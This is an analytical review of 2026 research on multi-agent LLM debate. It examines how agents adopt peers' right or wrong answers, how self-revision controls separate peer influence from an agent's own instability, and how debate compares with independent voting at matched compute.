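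Step-by-step reasoning was the one exception in Hussain and Nielbo's study. On MMLU subjects where the models could work out the answer, it improved resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of right ones by 9.6. This seems to contradict Qu and colleagues, but Hussain and Nielbo's agents gave their initial answers without reasoning. Once allowed to reason, an agent could correct some of its mistakes without help from its peers, and the measure would still count these corrections as acceptance of the peers' answers.

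### Measuring distance from the solution

With multiple-choice questions, every wrong answer counts the same. *Beyond Correctness*, a study presented at ICML 2026, instead used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles whose answers are grids of coloured cells. This lets an experimenter measure how far a wrong grid is from the right one. A simple way would be to count the wrong cells. If an agent's first grid had ten and its second had three, right-or-wrong scoring would record a wrong-to-wrong flip and no progress, even though the second grid is much closer to the solution.

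The study presented controlled sets of peer answers to an agent and tracked how its own answer moved. Agents were more likely to revise answers that lay further from the solution. When they revised incorrect answers, they tended to move towards the solution, even if they didn't reach it. A count of beneficial flips would miss these partial improvements. The movement doesn't show that the agents recognised better arguments, because regression to the mean would produce some of it even if they ignored their peers.

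Correct agents were particularly likely to switch to their peers' wrong answers when those answers were nearly correct. This is the kind of mistake that a competent peer makes, and it is also the hardest to spot. Some harmful flips therefore leave the agent close to the correct answer, although right-or-wrong scoring counts them the same as any other harmful flip. Whether a near miss is good enough depends on the task, since a program with one wrong line may not run.

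### From scripted peers to real groups

A harmful flip rate measured with peers who all give the same wrong answer applies only when a correct agent meets such a group. If seven agents were each right 60% of the time and made independent errors, a correct agent would find all six of its peers wrong in only 0.4% of cases, and even then the six would seldom agree on one wrong answer. Shared errors make unanimous wrong answers more common in real groups, but the scripted experiments don't measure how common. To predict the number of harmful flips in a real group, an experimenter would need to know the flip rate for each combination of peer answers and how often each combination occurs.

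The wrong answers also differ from those in real debates. Qu and colleagues assigned the peers' wrong option without regard to its plausibility, as did Hussain and Nielbo on the multiple-choice tests. Qu and colleagues' peers also gave no reasons. Real peers tend to choose a tempting wrong option, and they can defend it with a worked argument. Scripted experiments could therefore understate how persuasive a wrong group is, as well as the value of correct peers, who in a real debate can explain the answer and reply to objections.

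Scripted peers also remove the usual correlation between agreement and truth. In a group of reasonably accurate agents, a unanimous answer is more often right than wrong, but an experimenter can script six peers to agree on a wrong answer as often as on a right one. An agent that gives weight to unanimity may therefore be using a sensible rule that the experiment is designed to defeat.

Evidence from live debates is still needed, and some of it is consistent with Qu and colleagues' claim. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) reports that on AIME problems, under two standard debate methods, correct agents were more likely to switch to a wrong answer than wrong agents were to switch to the correct one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a wrong agent can switch to hundreds of other wrong answers but only one correct answer. Some of these agents would also have changed their answers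 without peers, which is why Hao and colleagues combined constructed peers with controls for changes an agent makes on its own.

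## Separating peer influence from an agent's own instability

*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, by Hao and colleagues, relies on a self-revision control, in which an agent reconsiders a question without seeing peers' responses. They found that many answer changes that looked like peer influence also occurred without peers, and that the balance between harmful and beneficial changes depended heavily on whether the agent had a correct peer to follow.

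### Three versions of the second round

The five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,040 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In the self-revision control, the prompt contained the question, the agent's previous answer and a request to reconsider. The answer-only condition added the other four agents' answers under anonymous labels, and the full-reasoning condition also added their reasoning. The prompts contained no mention of a majority or of the peers' reliability.

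Without peers, agents changed 36.98% of their answers. They changed 46.85% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.56% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. An experimenter who had shown agents only their peers' answers, with no peer-free condition for comparison, could easily have attributed all of the changes to the peers.

The 37% control rate is high partly because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which the agents split. Copies of one model disagree only where that model's answers are unstable, so these are the questions on which an agent is most likely to change its answer without peer influence. We can't apply that rate to the other 3,860 questions. The main runs used a temperature of zero, so deliberate randomness doesn't explain the high rate.

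The prompt also affects how often answers change. It includes the agent's previous answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the agent has to solve the problem again. In the full-reasoning condition, the agent reads four arguments from its peers and none of its own, which may bias that comparison towards the peers. When Hao and colleagues varied only the prompt in a separate test without peers, 8.8% of answers changed under one version and 16.7% under the other. A control is therefore informative only if its prompt matches the debate prompt in everything except the peers' responses.

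### Agents that were stable without peers

Peers' answers raised the flip rate by 9.87 percentage points, or 513 pairs. This net figure understates how many agents behaved differently once they saw their peers' answers. Hao and colleagues sorted the pairs by what each agent did in all three conditions. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
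| Changed its answer without peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable without peers, but adopted a peer's answer when shown answers only | 960 | 18.5% |
| Stable without peers, and adopted a peer's answer only when shown reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer throughout | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other | 143 | 2.8% |

The paper calls the 960 cases strict conformity and divides them by the 3,277 pairs that were stable without peers, which gives a rate of 29.30%. It excludes the other 1,923 pairs because if an agent changes its answer even without peers, its agreement with a peer would be weak evidence of influence.

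Excluding agents that were unstable without peers removes much of the apparent influence. In the answer-only condition, 2,141 agents switched to a peer's answer, but 1,181 of them had also changed their answers in the control. Of the 501 initially correct agents that adopted a peer's wrong answer, 206 had also been unstable without peers.

Peers can also make an agent less likely to change its answer. The answer-only condition produced only 513 more flips than the control, even though at least 960 agents that were stable in the control flipped. At least 447 agents must therefore have changed their answers when alone but kept them when they saw their peers' answers. Some may have kept their answers because a peer agreed with them, and others may have behaved differently from one run to the next.

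That last possibility is also the main weakness of the 29.30% figure, because each agent went through the control only once. Suppose agents ignore their peers, and each has the same 37% chance of changing its answer whenever it reconsiders. Of the agents that were stable in the control, 37% would then change in the next condition, more than the share Hao and colleagues observed. If some agents always change and the rest never do, chance would produce no changes among the stable ones. A second run of the control would show which case is closer to the truth. Requiring the new answer to match a peer's helps a little, but copies of the same model often give the same answers even without influencing each other.

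Results from other models help to settle whether the effect is real.

| Model | Questions that split the group | Changed without peers | Strict conformity among stable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 36.98% | 29.30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.91% | 21.90% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.07% | 38.67% |

If an agent is equally likely to change its answer each time it reconsiders, chance alone can't make stable agents change more often than agents do overall. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that limits chance changes to 11.9%, so peers must account for at least ten points of its 21.9%. GPT-4o's agents changed too often alone for this limit to help, but their flip rate rose by about ten points when peers' answers appeared. On GPQA, raising the temperature from zero to one increased GPT-4o's changes without peers from 39% to 47%, while strict conformity fell from 29% to 27%. If most strict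 conformity came from chance changes, it would probably have risen too.

Subtracting the flip rate without peers from the flip rate with peers can fail to measure peer influence. Qwen3-Plus's flip rate fell from 74.07% without peers to 47.83% when agents saw peers' answers, so subtraction would imply negative peer influence. Yet 39% of its stable agents adopted a peer's answer. Those stable agents are only about a quarter of the total, and they may be unusual in other ways.

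### Other ways to match the comparison

Removing the peers also shortens the prompt and leaves the agent with nothing new to read. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, instead replaced a peer's argument with neutral filler of the same length. The agents debated 50 opinion questions on political and social issues, and Qian measured how strongly two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, endorsed their own earlier statements after reading either the argument or the filler. When both sides had reported mild disagreement, the models endorsed their earlier statements less after a real argument than after filler, especially Qwen3.8-27B.

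In every group that Qian tested, including groups of GPT-5.6 models, agents ended with the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. A peer's argument can therefore weaken an agent's support for its position without causing a flip. These questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the agents were right to keep their positions.

Another problem is that agents may change their answers on different questions in debate than alone. Batra and colleagues checked whether this could explain why answer changes in debate were more often settled before the agent wrote any reasoning than changes made alone. Among only the questions where answers changed in both conditions, the difference remained, at 41, 16 and 36 percentage points for their three models.

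### How many agents could have been corrected

Strict conformity includes good changes as well as bad ones. Of the 3,277 stable agents, 1,466 were initially correct and 1,811 were initially wrong.

| | Initially correct | Initially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable agents | 1,466 | 1,811 |
| Adopted a peer's wrong answer | 295 (20.1%) | 316 (17.4%) |
| Adopted a peer's correct answer | not applicable | 349 (19.3%) |
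| Had a peer whose answer could change the score | 1,466 | 920 |
| Adopted such an answer, as a share of those agents | 20.1% | 37.9% |

On these figures, the harmful rate (20.1%) and the beneficial rate (19.3%) are almost equal, but correct and wrong agents didn't have equal opportunities to flip. When a question splits the group, every correct agent has at least one wrong peer, so it could make a harmful flip by adopting that peer's answer. Of the 1,811 wrong agents, 891 had only wrong peers and therefore had no correct answer to adopt.

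Only 920 of the initially wrong agents had at least one peer with the correct answer. Among these, the beneficial rate was 349/920, or 37.9%, nearly twice the harmful rate. The overall rate of 19.3% is still the right one for calculating the effect on accuracy, because the group's accuracy also depends on the agents that had no correct peer. The 37.9% rate is better for judging whether agents accept a correction when one is available.

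The comparison between 20.1% and 37.9% is also hard to interpret because agents respond to the number of peers behind an answer. Suppose agents adopt a wrong answer 10% of the time when one peer gives it and 40% of the time when three do. For a correct answer, the rates are 15% and 50%. If 80% of correct agents face one wrong peer and the rest face three, while 75% of wrong agents face three correct peers and the rest face one, the overall rates are 16% and 41%. Much of that 25-point gap arises because wrong agents face three peers more often. Weighting the one-peer and three-peer cases equally for both groups gives rates of 25% and 32.5%, a gap of 7.5 points.

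Hao and colleagues standardised their results by peer support in roughly this way. Afterwards, the beneficial rate was still 8.75 points higher than the harmful rate, about half the original gap of 17.8 points. They claim this only for their main setting, GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

Standardising by support doesn't remove differences in difficulty. The peers are copies of the same model, so if one of them found the correct answer, the model can solve the question at least sometimes. An agent may recognise such an answer more easily than one the model could never produce. The 37.9% is therefore probably too optimistic when someone supplies the correct answer to a question the model can't solve.

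The same problem affects another of their results. An agent's final accuracy rose steeply with the number of correct peers, from 5.6% in the lowest group to 14.0%, 61.2%, and then 89.2% in the highest. Agents may well have followed their peers, but the questions that more peers answered correctly are also easier for the model.

### Why early summaries describe more harm

Some early summaries of the paper present the 29.3% as the rate of harmful conformity. The first version, from June 2026, supported this reading by describing strict conformity as mostly harmful, with 63.6% of cases going from correct to wrong. The October 2026 version instead describes the adoptions as including corrections, new errors and changes between wrong answers.

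Strict conformity covers 960 cases, and 63.6% of these is 611, the sum of the 295 harmful flips and the 316 wrong-to-wrong flips. To produce the discrepancy, the first version must have counted every adoption of a wrong answer as harmful, even by agents that were already wrong. Only 30.7% of the adoptions went from correct to wrong, while 36.4% went from wrong to correct.

The first version also reported that "self-degradation" was far more common than self-correction when agents reconsidered alone. Among 525 GPQA pairs, it counted 142 cases of self-degradation and 64 of self-correction. If all 142 had started out correct, accuracy would have fallen by about 15 points. But the paper gives accuracy for 60 GPQA questions, and on those, accuracy rose slightly in the control, from 32.3% to 33.7%. Flips from one wrong answer to another probably make up much of the self-degradation category too.

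Of the 960 agents that adopted a peer's answer, 295 were right before and 349 were right after, so following their peers made them slightly more accurate overall.

### How a peer presents a wrong answer

In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the content of a peer's reasoning or merely to its presence. A scripted peer gave a wrong answer to each of 500 questions in one of three ways. It stated the answer alone, added generic text, or added an argument about the question itself. The generic text, such as a claim that the option fitted "the overall context of the question", would have suited almost any answer. One of the specific arguments used a patient's symptoms to support the wrong diagnosis.

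The table shows how much each addition changed the share of agents that adopted the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | From bare answer to generic text | From generic text to specific argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +13.4 | +8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −12.0 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3-Plus | −1.4 | +18.0 |

GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer more often when it came with generic text that gave no real reason, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so less often. All three models adopted wrong answers most often when the peer gave a specific argument. The specific arguments also differed from the generic text in length and presentation, so we can't attribute the whole increase to their content.

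Some apparent adoptions of the peer's answer may have been returns to an answer the target model already favoured. The model had initially been right on 253 of the 500 questions, and on 193 it had given the same wrong answer that the peer later offered.

This experiment replaced a stronger claim from the first version, that generic reasoning led 20–39% of otherwise resistant agents to adopt a wrong answer. Agents counted as resistant if they kept their answers both alone and after seeing a bare wrong answer. Their adoption rate for bare answers was zero by construction, so any later change, even a random one, looked like an effect of the generic text. Across all 500 questions, GPT-4o's adoption rate rose only from 63.6% with bare answers to 65.6% with generic reasoning. The first version attributed this small rise to a ceiling effect, but specific wrong arguments raised the rate to 77.8%,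 so the rate had room to rise further.

### Telling agents not to follow their peers

Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful adoption by prompting agents to change their answers only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong, not merely because others had chosen differently.

In the most favourable test, they applied the prompt to 294 agents that were initially correct, stable without peers and predicted to be at high risk of a harmful flip. Harmful adoption fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and final accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But every agent started with the correct answer, so an instruction to resist peers could hardly do harm. Selecting these agents also required the answer key, which a real system wouldn't have.

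Without the answer key, a predictor could still use information such as how the group's first answers were divided to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer. It ranked a randomly chosen adopter above a randomly chosen non-adopter about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For harmful adoptions, this fell to 66%, so the same information is much less useful for judging whether an agent should follow its peers than for predicting whether it will.

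They then gave the prompt to the fifth of all agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. In this group, the first version reports the following changes:

| Measure | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adoption of any peer's answer | −9.04 |
| Beneficial adoption | −2.12 |
| Other adoption | −6.92 |
| Accuracy | −0.77 |

The fall in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the fall in beneficial adoption was borderline. The prompt prevented more than three times as many other adoptions as beneficial ones. Only 19.4% of these agents had started with the correct answer, so most of the other adoptions it prevented were probably changes from one wrong answer to another, and preventing those doesn't affect accuracy. A developer who measured only the fall in what the first version calls "negative" adoption would think the prompt had worked much better than it did.

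### The effect on the group's answer

Reading their peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but the group's majority answer was right 77.35% of the time either way. Reading peers' reasoning also used 57% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). The percentage matches 3,790 correct answers out of all 4,900 questions, so it appears to include questions on which the agents agreed from the start.

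The individual and group results are compatible, because an agent that joins a correct majority raises average accuracy without changing the vote. If the peers' reasoning corrected more majority answers in this experiment than the control did, it must also have turned enough correct majority answers wrong to cancel the gain.

### Two conclusions that seem to conflict

Qu and colleagues concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents adopted a correct peer's answer more often than correct agents adopted a wrong peer's answer. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

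| | Hao and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GPT-4o | Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Peers | Four copies, giving their real first answers | Six scripted peers |
| Questions | Only those that split the group | All questions in the sample |
| Baseline | The agent reconsiders alone | Three of the six peers give the correct answer |
| Counted changes | Adoptions of a peer's answer by stable agents | All changes between correct and wrong |

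The choice of models alone could account for a large difference. Hao and colleagues also tested cases that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had initially answered correctly, showing each model three peers who supported the same wrong answer and one who supported the correct one. GPT-4o adopted the majority's answer in only 4.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 1.38%. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, six unanimous peers overturned 62.9% of correct answers. The presence of a correct peer probably explains some of this gap, since Hussain and Nielbo found that one dissenter made agents more resistant.

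A harmful flip rate also depends on which correct answers the experimenter includes, because an agent that can readily solve a problem has more reason to reject a wrong answer. GPT-4o's rate of 4.05% is far below the 20.1% that Hao and colleagues found for correct agents on split questions. Most of the cases in GPT-4o's test probably came from easier questions, because both models had to get them right.

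Difficulty affects corrections in a similar way. Qu and colleagues' scripted peers gave the correct answer even to questions that the agent might have been unable to solve. In Hao and colleagues' groups, a correct answer appeared only if a copy of the same model had found it, which should make corrections easier to accept there, whatever the models' general tendency to follow their peers.

The studies also use different baselines. Qu and colleagues compare against a mixed group that already leans towards the correct answer, which leaves more room for harmful flips to increase, while Hao and colleagues compare against an agent that sees no peers. Agents' opportunity to correct their answers doesn't explain the disagreement, though, because every wrong agent in Qu and colleagues' unanimously correct condition had correct peers.

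Neither result therefore gives a general ratio of misleading to correcting influence. To test the disagreement directly, an experimenter could give the same agents the same questions with scripted peers, match the number of votes for correct and wrong answers, and include a control without peers. Comparing questions the model sometimes solves with those it never solves would show how much of the difference comes from difficulty.

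### When following a bare answer is reasonable

Agents in the answer-only condition adopted their peers' answers without seeing any reasons. Their agreement isn't necessarily unfounded, because an answer alone can be evidence.

Suppose agents are right 60% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are independent. An agent chooses A, then sees that one peer also chose A and three chose B. With the agent's own vote, A has two votes and B has three, so B now has a 60% chance of being correct. The agent should switch, even though it has seen no argument for B. But the agent would see the same answers if two of the peers who chose B had copied the third. B would then have only one independent vote, and A would have a 60% chance of being correct.

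In Hao and colleagues' groups, the peers had not communicated before their answers appeared, so none had copied another. But they were all instances of GPT-4o, so they were likely to share its mistakes. Their answers mainly showed an agent what its own model tends to say about the question. This can help an agent that happened to give an unusual answer, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the instances make.

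The small gain in accuracy among the 960 adopters is consistent with this. They were right 30.7% of the time before they followed their peers and 36.4% of the time afterwards, so following was slightly better for them than keeping their original answers, although most of the answers they adopted were wrong.

To judge whether adoption is well founded, an experimenter needs to know whether it depends on things that make a peer's answer better evidence. Encouragingly, Batra and colleagues found that when they described the source of a message, a stated record of past accuracy affected agents' preferences more than professional status did, in all three models. Identical text also influenced an agent differently when they attributed it to the agent itself instead of a peer. That could be a bias, or it could be reasonable, since repeating an agent's own argument gives it no new evidence.

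A useful next step would be to vary whether agents believe their peers answered independently. An experimenter could show every agent the same answers from three peers, but tell some agents that the peers had worked separately and others that two of them had copied the third. Agents that treat their peers' answers as evidence should follow them less often when told about the copying.

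## Comparing debating groups with agents that never talk

The self-revision control shows what individual agents do when they can't see their peers. Anyone choosing between systems also needs to know whether debate gives better answers than other uses of the same amount of computation. Beneficial flips alone don't show that it does, because making extra attempts and voting on the answers can also correct mistakes.

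### What each baseline isolates

Suppose three agents answer a question, then revise their answers twice after reading one another's responses, for a total of nine model calls. An experimenter can compare the group's final vote with any of these baselines.

| Baseline | Calls | What distinguishes the debate from it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent answers once | 1 | More answers, a vote, the chance to revise, and peers' responses |
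| Independent vote on the three initial answers | 3 | The chance to revise, and peers' responses |
| Independent vote among nine samples | 9 | Six revised answers in place of six more first attempts |
| Self-revision, then a vote | 9 | Peers' responses |
| Revision after reading text about other questions, then a vote | 9 | The relevance of what the agents read |

The choice of baseline can decide whether debate appears to work. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three agents and 73.3% with nine. A three-agent debate that ended with the right answer 70% of the time would beat a single agent by ten points and a vote on its own initial answers by about five, but it would do worse than a vote among nine agents.

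Adding samples makes a majority vote less accurate when the model usually gets the question wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time, a vote among three samples is right 21.6% of the time and a vote among nine is right 9.9% of the time. Yet at least one of three agents will have the correct answer 65.7% of the time. Debate has its best chance of beating a vote on these questions, provided the other agents can recognise the correct answer when they read it.

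### Matching the budget

Counting calls is the simplest way to give two methods the same budget, but a call in a later round of debate takes more compute than a first attempt because the agent also has to read its peers' responses. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, measured the difference for 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. They compared debates with three agents and three rounds, counting the initial answers as a round, with votes among nine samples from the same model. The debates generated only 1.06 times as many tokens as the votes, but they used 3.4 times as many when the tokens the models read are included, and they took 1.6 times as long to run. With the same total number of tokens as the debate, the vote could have used about 31 samples instead of nine.

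Another way to match budgets is to limit how many tokens each method may generate. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed 960 generated tokens per question for a single answer, a vote among three samples or a debate. The debate took seven calls, as two agents each made three statements and a moderator then decided. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, Llama-3.1-8B typically generated 26 tokens for the three votes and 518 for the debate, about 20 times as many. The debate used only 2.4 times as many tokens in total, because every call had to read about 2,000 tokens of passages, which made up most of the total for both methods. Reporting calls, generated tokens and total tokens lets readers use whichever measure fits their own costs.

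A limit can also unfairly lower one side's score without anyone noticing. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some long debates filled the models' context windows (the most text a model can handle at once). Agents then returned empty answers, which the scoring counted as wrong. Debate trailed the matching votes by 1.84 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after the experimenters reran the affected debates with larger windows.

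On GPQA, the error favored debate instead. A 4,096-token limit cut off eight reasoning models before they finished. This hurt the independent samples more than the debates, where agents could finish sooner by building on their peers' answers. When the models had enough tokens to finish, debate's 3.2-point lead became a statistically insignificant deficit of 0.6 points.

### Debate against an independent vote

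Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored lower on grade-school maths problems than a vote among the same number of independent answers. The gains that earlier studies attributed to debate, after comparing it with a single agent, could therefore have come from voting.

Choi and colleagues proved that debate leaves expected belief unchanged, and they also ran a broader comparison. They tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In different designs, the agents read all of their peers' responses, read only some of them, or passed their responses to a central agent that combined them. Each design ran for two, three and five rounds. The baseline was a vote on the five initial answers, which used a third as many calls as a debate in which every agent gave an initial answer and then responded in two further rounds.

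| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the initial answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, arithmetic accounts for the whole difference between debate and voting. Voting got 99% of the arithmetic problems right, while the best debate set-up got 76%, less than one agent alone. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%, as calculated from the published scores. For Llama, voting stayed more than two points ahead of debate even without arithmetic. The results support the claim that voting does at least as well as debate for these models, but they don't show that exchanging answers usually lowers accuracy.

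Ferreira and colleagues' comparison with nine samples is a harder test for debate. The table shows average accuracy across their 23 models, on 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

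Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points wherever there was much room to improve. It scored about the same as the vote on three benchmarks and 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA, the only significant difference between debate and the vote. The models are small by current standards, partly by design, because debate can add little when a stronger model already answers nearly every question correctly.

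In the same study, beneficial flips outnumbered harmful ones even though the debate did no better than voting. Across all agent-question pairs, 7.6% were beneficial flips and 4.0% were harmful, so the average agent's accuracy rose 3.6 points from its first answer. This gain looks real, because random re-answering would produce equal shares on average. However, voting also improves on the average agent, and a vote over nine samples matched the debate without any exchange between agents.

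Ferreira and colleagues also found that debate overturned a wrong initial majority in 63.7% of cases when the group mixed different models and in 42.9% when all the agents ran on the same one. This is encouraging for mixed groups, but these rates also need to be compared with those for agents that answer again without talking. If three agents who are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question answered again independently, their new majority would be right in 64.8% of the cases where the old one was wrong. It would also be wrong in 35.2% of the cases where the old one was right. Ferreira and colleagues don't report how often debate overturned correct majorities. Mixed groups may also correct more mistakes because their members make different errors, so at least one agent is more likely to have the right answer.

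For mixed groups, whether debate beats voting depends on which vote serves as the baseline. In ten such teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote on the initial answers to 87.2% after one exchange and 87.4% after two. But in the main comparison, which covered 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. Adding six independent answers to the initial three therefore helped slightly more than debate did, and the gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions.

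Writing biographies tests the models on a task without a fixed list of answers. Language models judged claims about 40 computer scientists against reference articles. Of the claims they could check, 55.6% were correct after debate, compared with 64.6% in nine independently written biographies. This comparison is weaker than the others because the debate's score pooled only three biographies per subject, and the number pooled seems to affect the score. The nine drafts scored ten points higher than a single draft, although pooling more drafts shouldn't by itself make the average claim more accurate. Ferreira and colleagues attribute part of that gain to unrepresentative single drafts.

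### Ten agents with two controls

Comparing debate with a vote among independent samples shows whether debate is worth using, but not why it succeeds or fails. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna added controls that help explain why. They gave each question to ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. Each agent answered, then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of all nine peers before revising. In the self-revision control, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated questions. In all three conditions, the team's answer was the most common final answer.

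The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large and unusual numbers into grade-school maths problems, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, labelled MMLU-Hard in the paper. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, and every other combination of model and benchmark used 100 questions. Each experiment ran three times.

| Model and benchmark | One agent | Debate | Self-revision | Unrelated text |
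|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Debate scored below self-revision in all six rows, although neither of Llama's differences was statistically significant. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Self-revision did much better here than in Huang and colleagues' test, where GPT-4 lost accuracy by reviewing its own work. One possible reason is that the first prompt asked for no more than four lines, which left a lot of room for improvement on the second attempt. A single Qwen agent that was given more space and told to check its work scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard, the same as ten self-revising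 agents, using about a tenth as many tokens.

The comparison with unrelated text is most informative for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where accuracy was 48.3% under self-revision, 31.3% when agents read text about other problems, and 20.7% when they read their peers' responses. Unrelated text therefore lowered accuracy by 17 points, compared with 27.6 for debate. Much of the harm seems to come from the model handling longer prompts poorly, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call "contextual fragility". Conformity is a poor explanation here, because the agents agreed less after debate than after self-revision.

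For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the unrelated text gave the best result. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that this text consisted of coherent solutions, from which an agent might pick up useful arithmetic or formatting. Using it as a control therefore isolates only the effect of the solutions' relevance, rather than the effect of reading in general.

Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard are the clearest case in which the team with more agreement was less accurate. On average, 90.1% of the agents gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-revision. Team accuracy was 60.7% after debate and 66.7% after self-revision.

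Debate accounts for only part of the difference in agreement. The agents began at 87.2% agreement, which debate raised by 2.9 points and self-revision lowered by 5.5. The accuracy gap is also less certain than the published significance test suggests. In the three runs, debate scored 63%, 65% and 54%, and self-revision scored 68%, 64% and 68%. The margins of error appear to have been calculated as if three runs on the same 100 questions were 300 separate questions, which would make them too narrow. At a sampling temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.4, debate scored 61.7% and self-revision 60.0%.

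### Better agents and a worse vote

The paper also gives the average accuracy of individual agents in the final round. Comparing it with the team's accuracy shows where debate does worse.

| Model and benchmark | Average agent, debate | Average agent, self-revision | Team vote, debate | Team vote, self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
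| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4% | 37.3% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 59.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 59.0% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

In three of the six rows, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after self-revision, but the team's vote was less accurate. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the average agent scored 4.7 points higher after debate than after self-revision, while the vote scored 1.7 points lower. The vote beat the average agent by 8.8 points after self-revision but by only 2.4 after debate, because agents that have converged make the same mistakes, so voting can no longer correct them.

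Hao and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which peers' reasoning improved individual agents but left the group's answer no more accurate. An experimenter who counts flips agent by agent would record a benefit that the system's user doesn't get.

### Reading the paper's measures of conformity

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report how often agents changed between right and wrong answers. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents changed 12.9% of their right answers to wrong ones and 18.9% of their wrong answers to right ones. With accuracy near 60%, the harmful flips removed about 7.7 points of accuracy and the beneficial flips restored about 7.6. The flips therefore produced no net gain, although the paper calls the pattern "net-constructive" and concludes that the vote must have wasted the agents' gains.

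The paper describes its harmful flip rate as the share of correct reasoning "destroyed by exposure to peer logic", but its main tables report the rate only for debate. A later comparison using Qwen on GSM-Hard found a rate of 6.9% in debate, 6.2% under self-revision and 7.1% with unrelated text. Nearly all of Qwen's harmful flips in debate could therefore have occurred without peers. The experiment doesn't support the same conclusion for Ministral, whose harmful flip rate in debate reached 70.0% on the same benchmark.

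Another measure, "modal sycophancy", seems misleadingly named. The main text defines it as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning to adopt the most common answer among its peers in the previous round. Qwen scored 85.5% on MMLU-Hard. The captions of two supplementary tables instead define it as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common peer answer, and the text discussing one of these tables adds that a match counts whether or not the agent had changed its answer. Under that definition, an agent that held the majority answer from the start and kept it would count as sycophantic.

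Several results suggest that the main figures follow the captions. In a trial with Qwen2.5-32B, modal sycophancy was 95.4%, but the harmful flip rate was zero and no team changed its answer in the last round. With the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, modal sycophancy was between 93.8% and 97.4%, although at most 6.1% of answers changed in any round.

The condition with unrelated text also suggests that the metric counts every match with the peers, not only switches. In that condition, the most common "peer" answer was a letter that belonged to other questions, and the three models scored between 23.9% and 25.4% on MMLU-Hard. With four options, chance would produce about 25% if every match counts, and normally much less if only switches count. The published code could confirm which definition the main tables use.

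If the measure counts every match, 85.5% is not evidence of conformity. The agents' initial agreement was 87.2%, so roughly that share would have matched the most common answer if every agent had kept its first answer. A more useful measure would be the share of agents starting outside the majority that later joined it, minus the share that moved to the same answer under self-revision.

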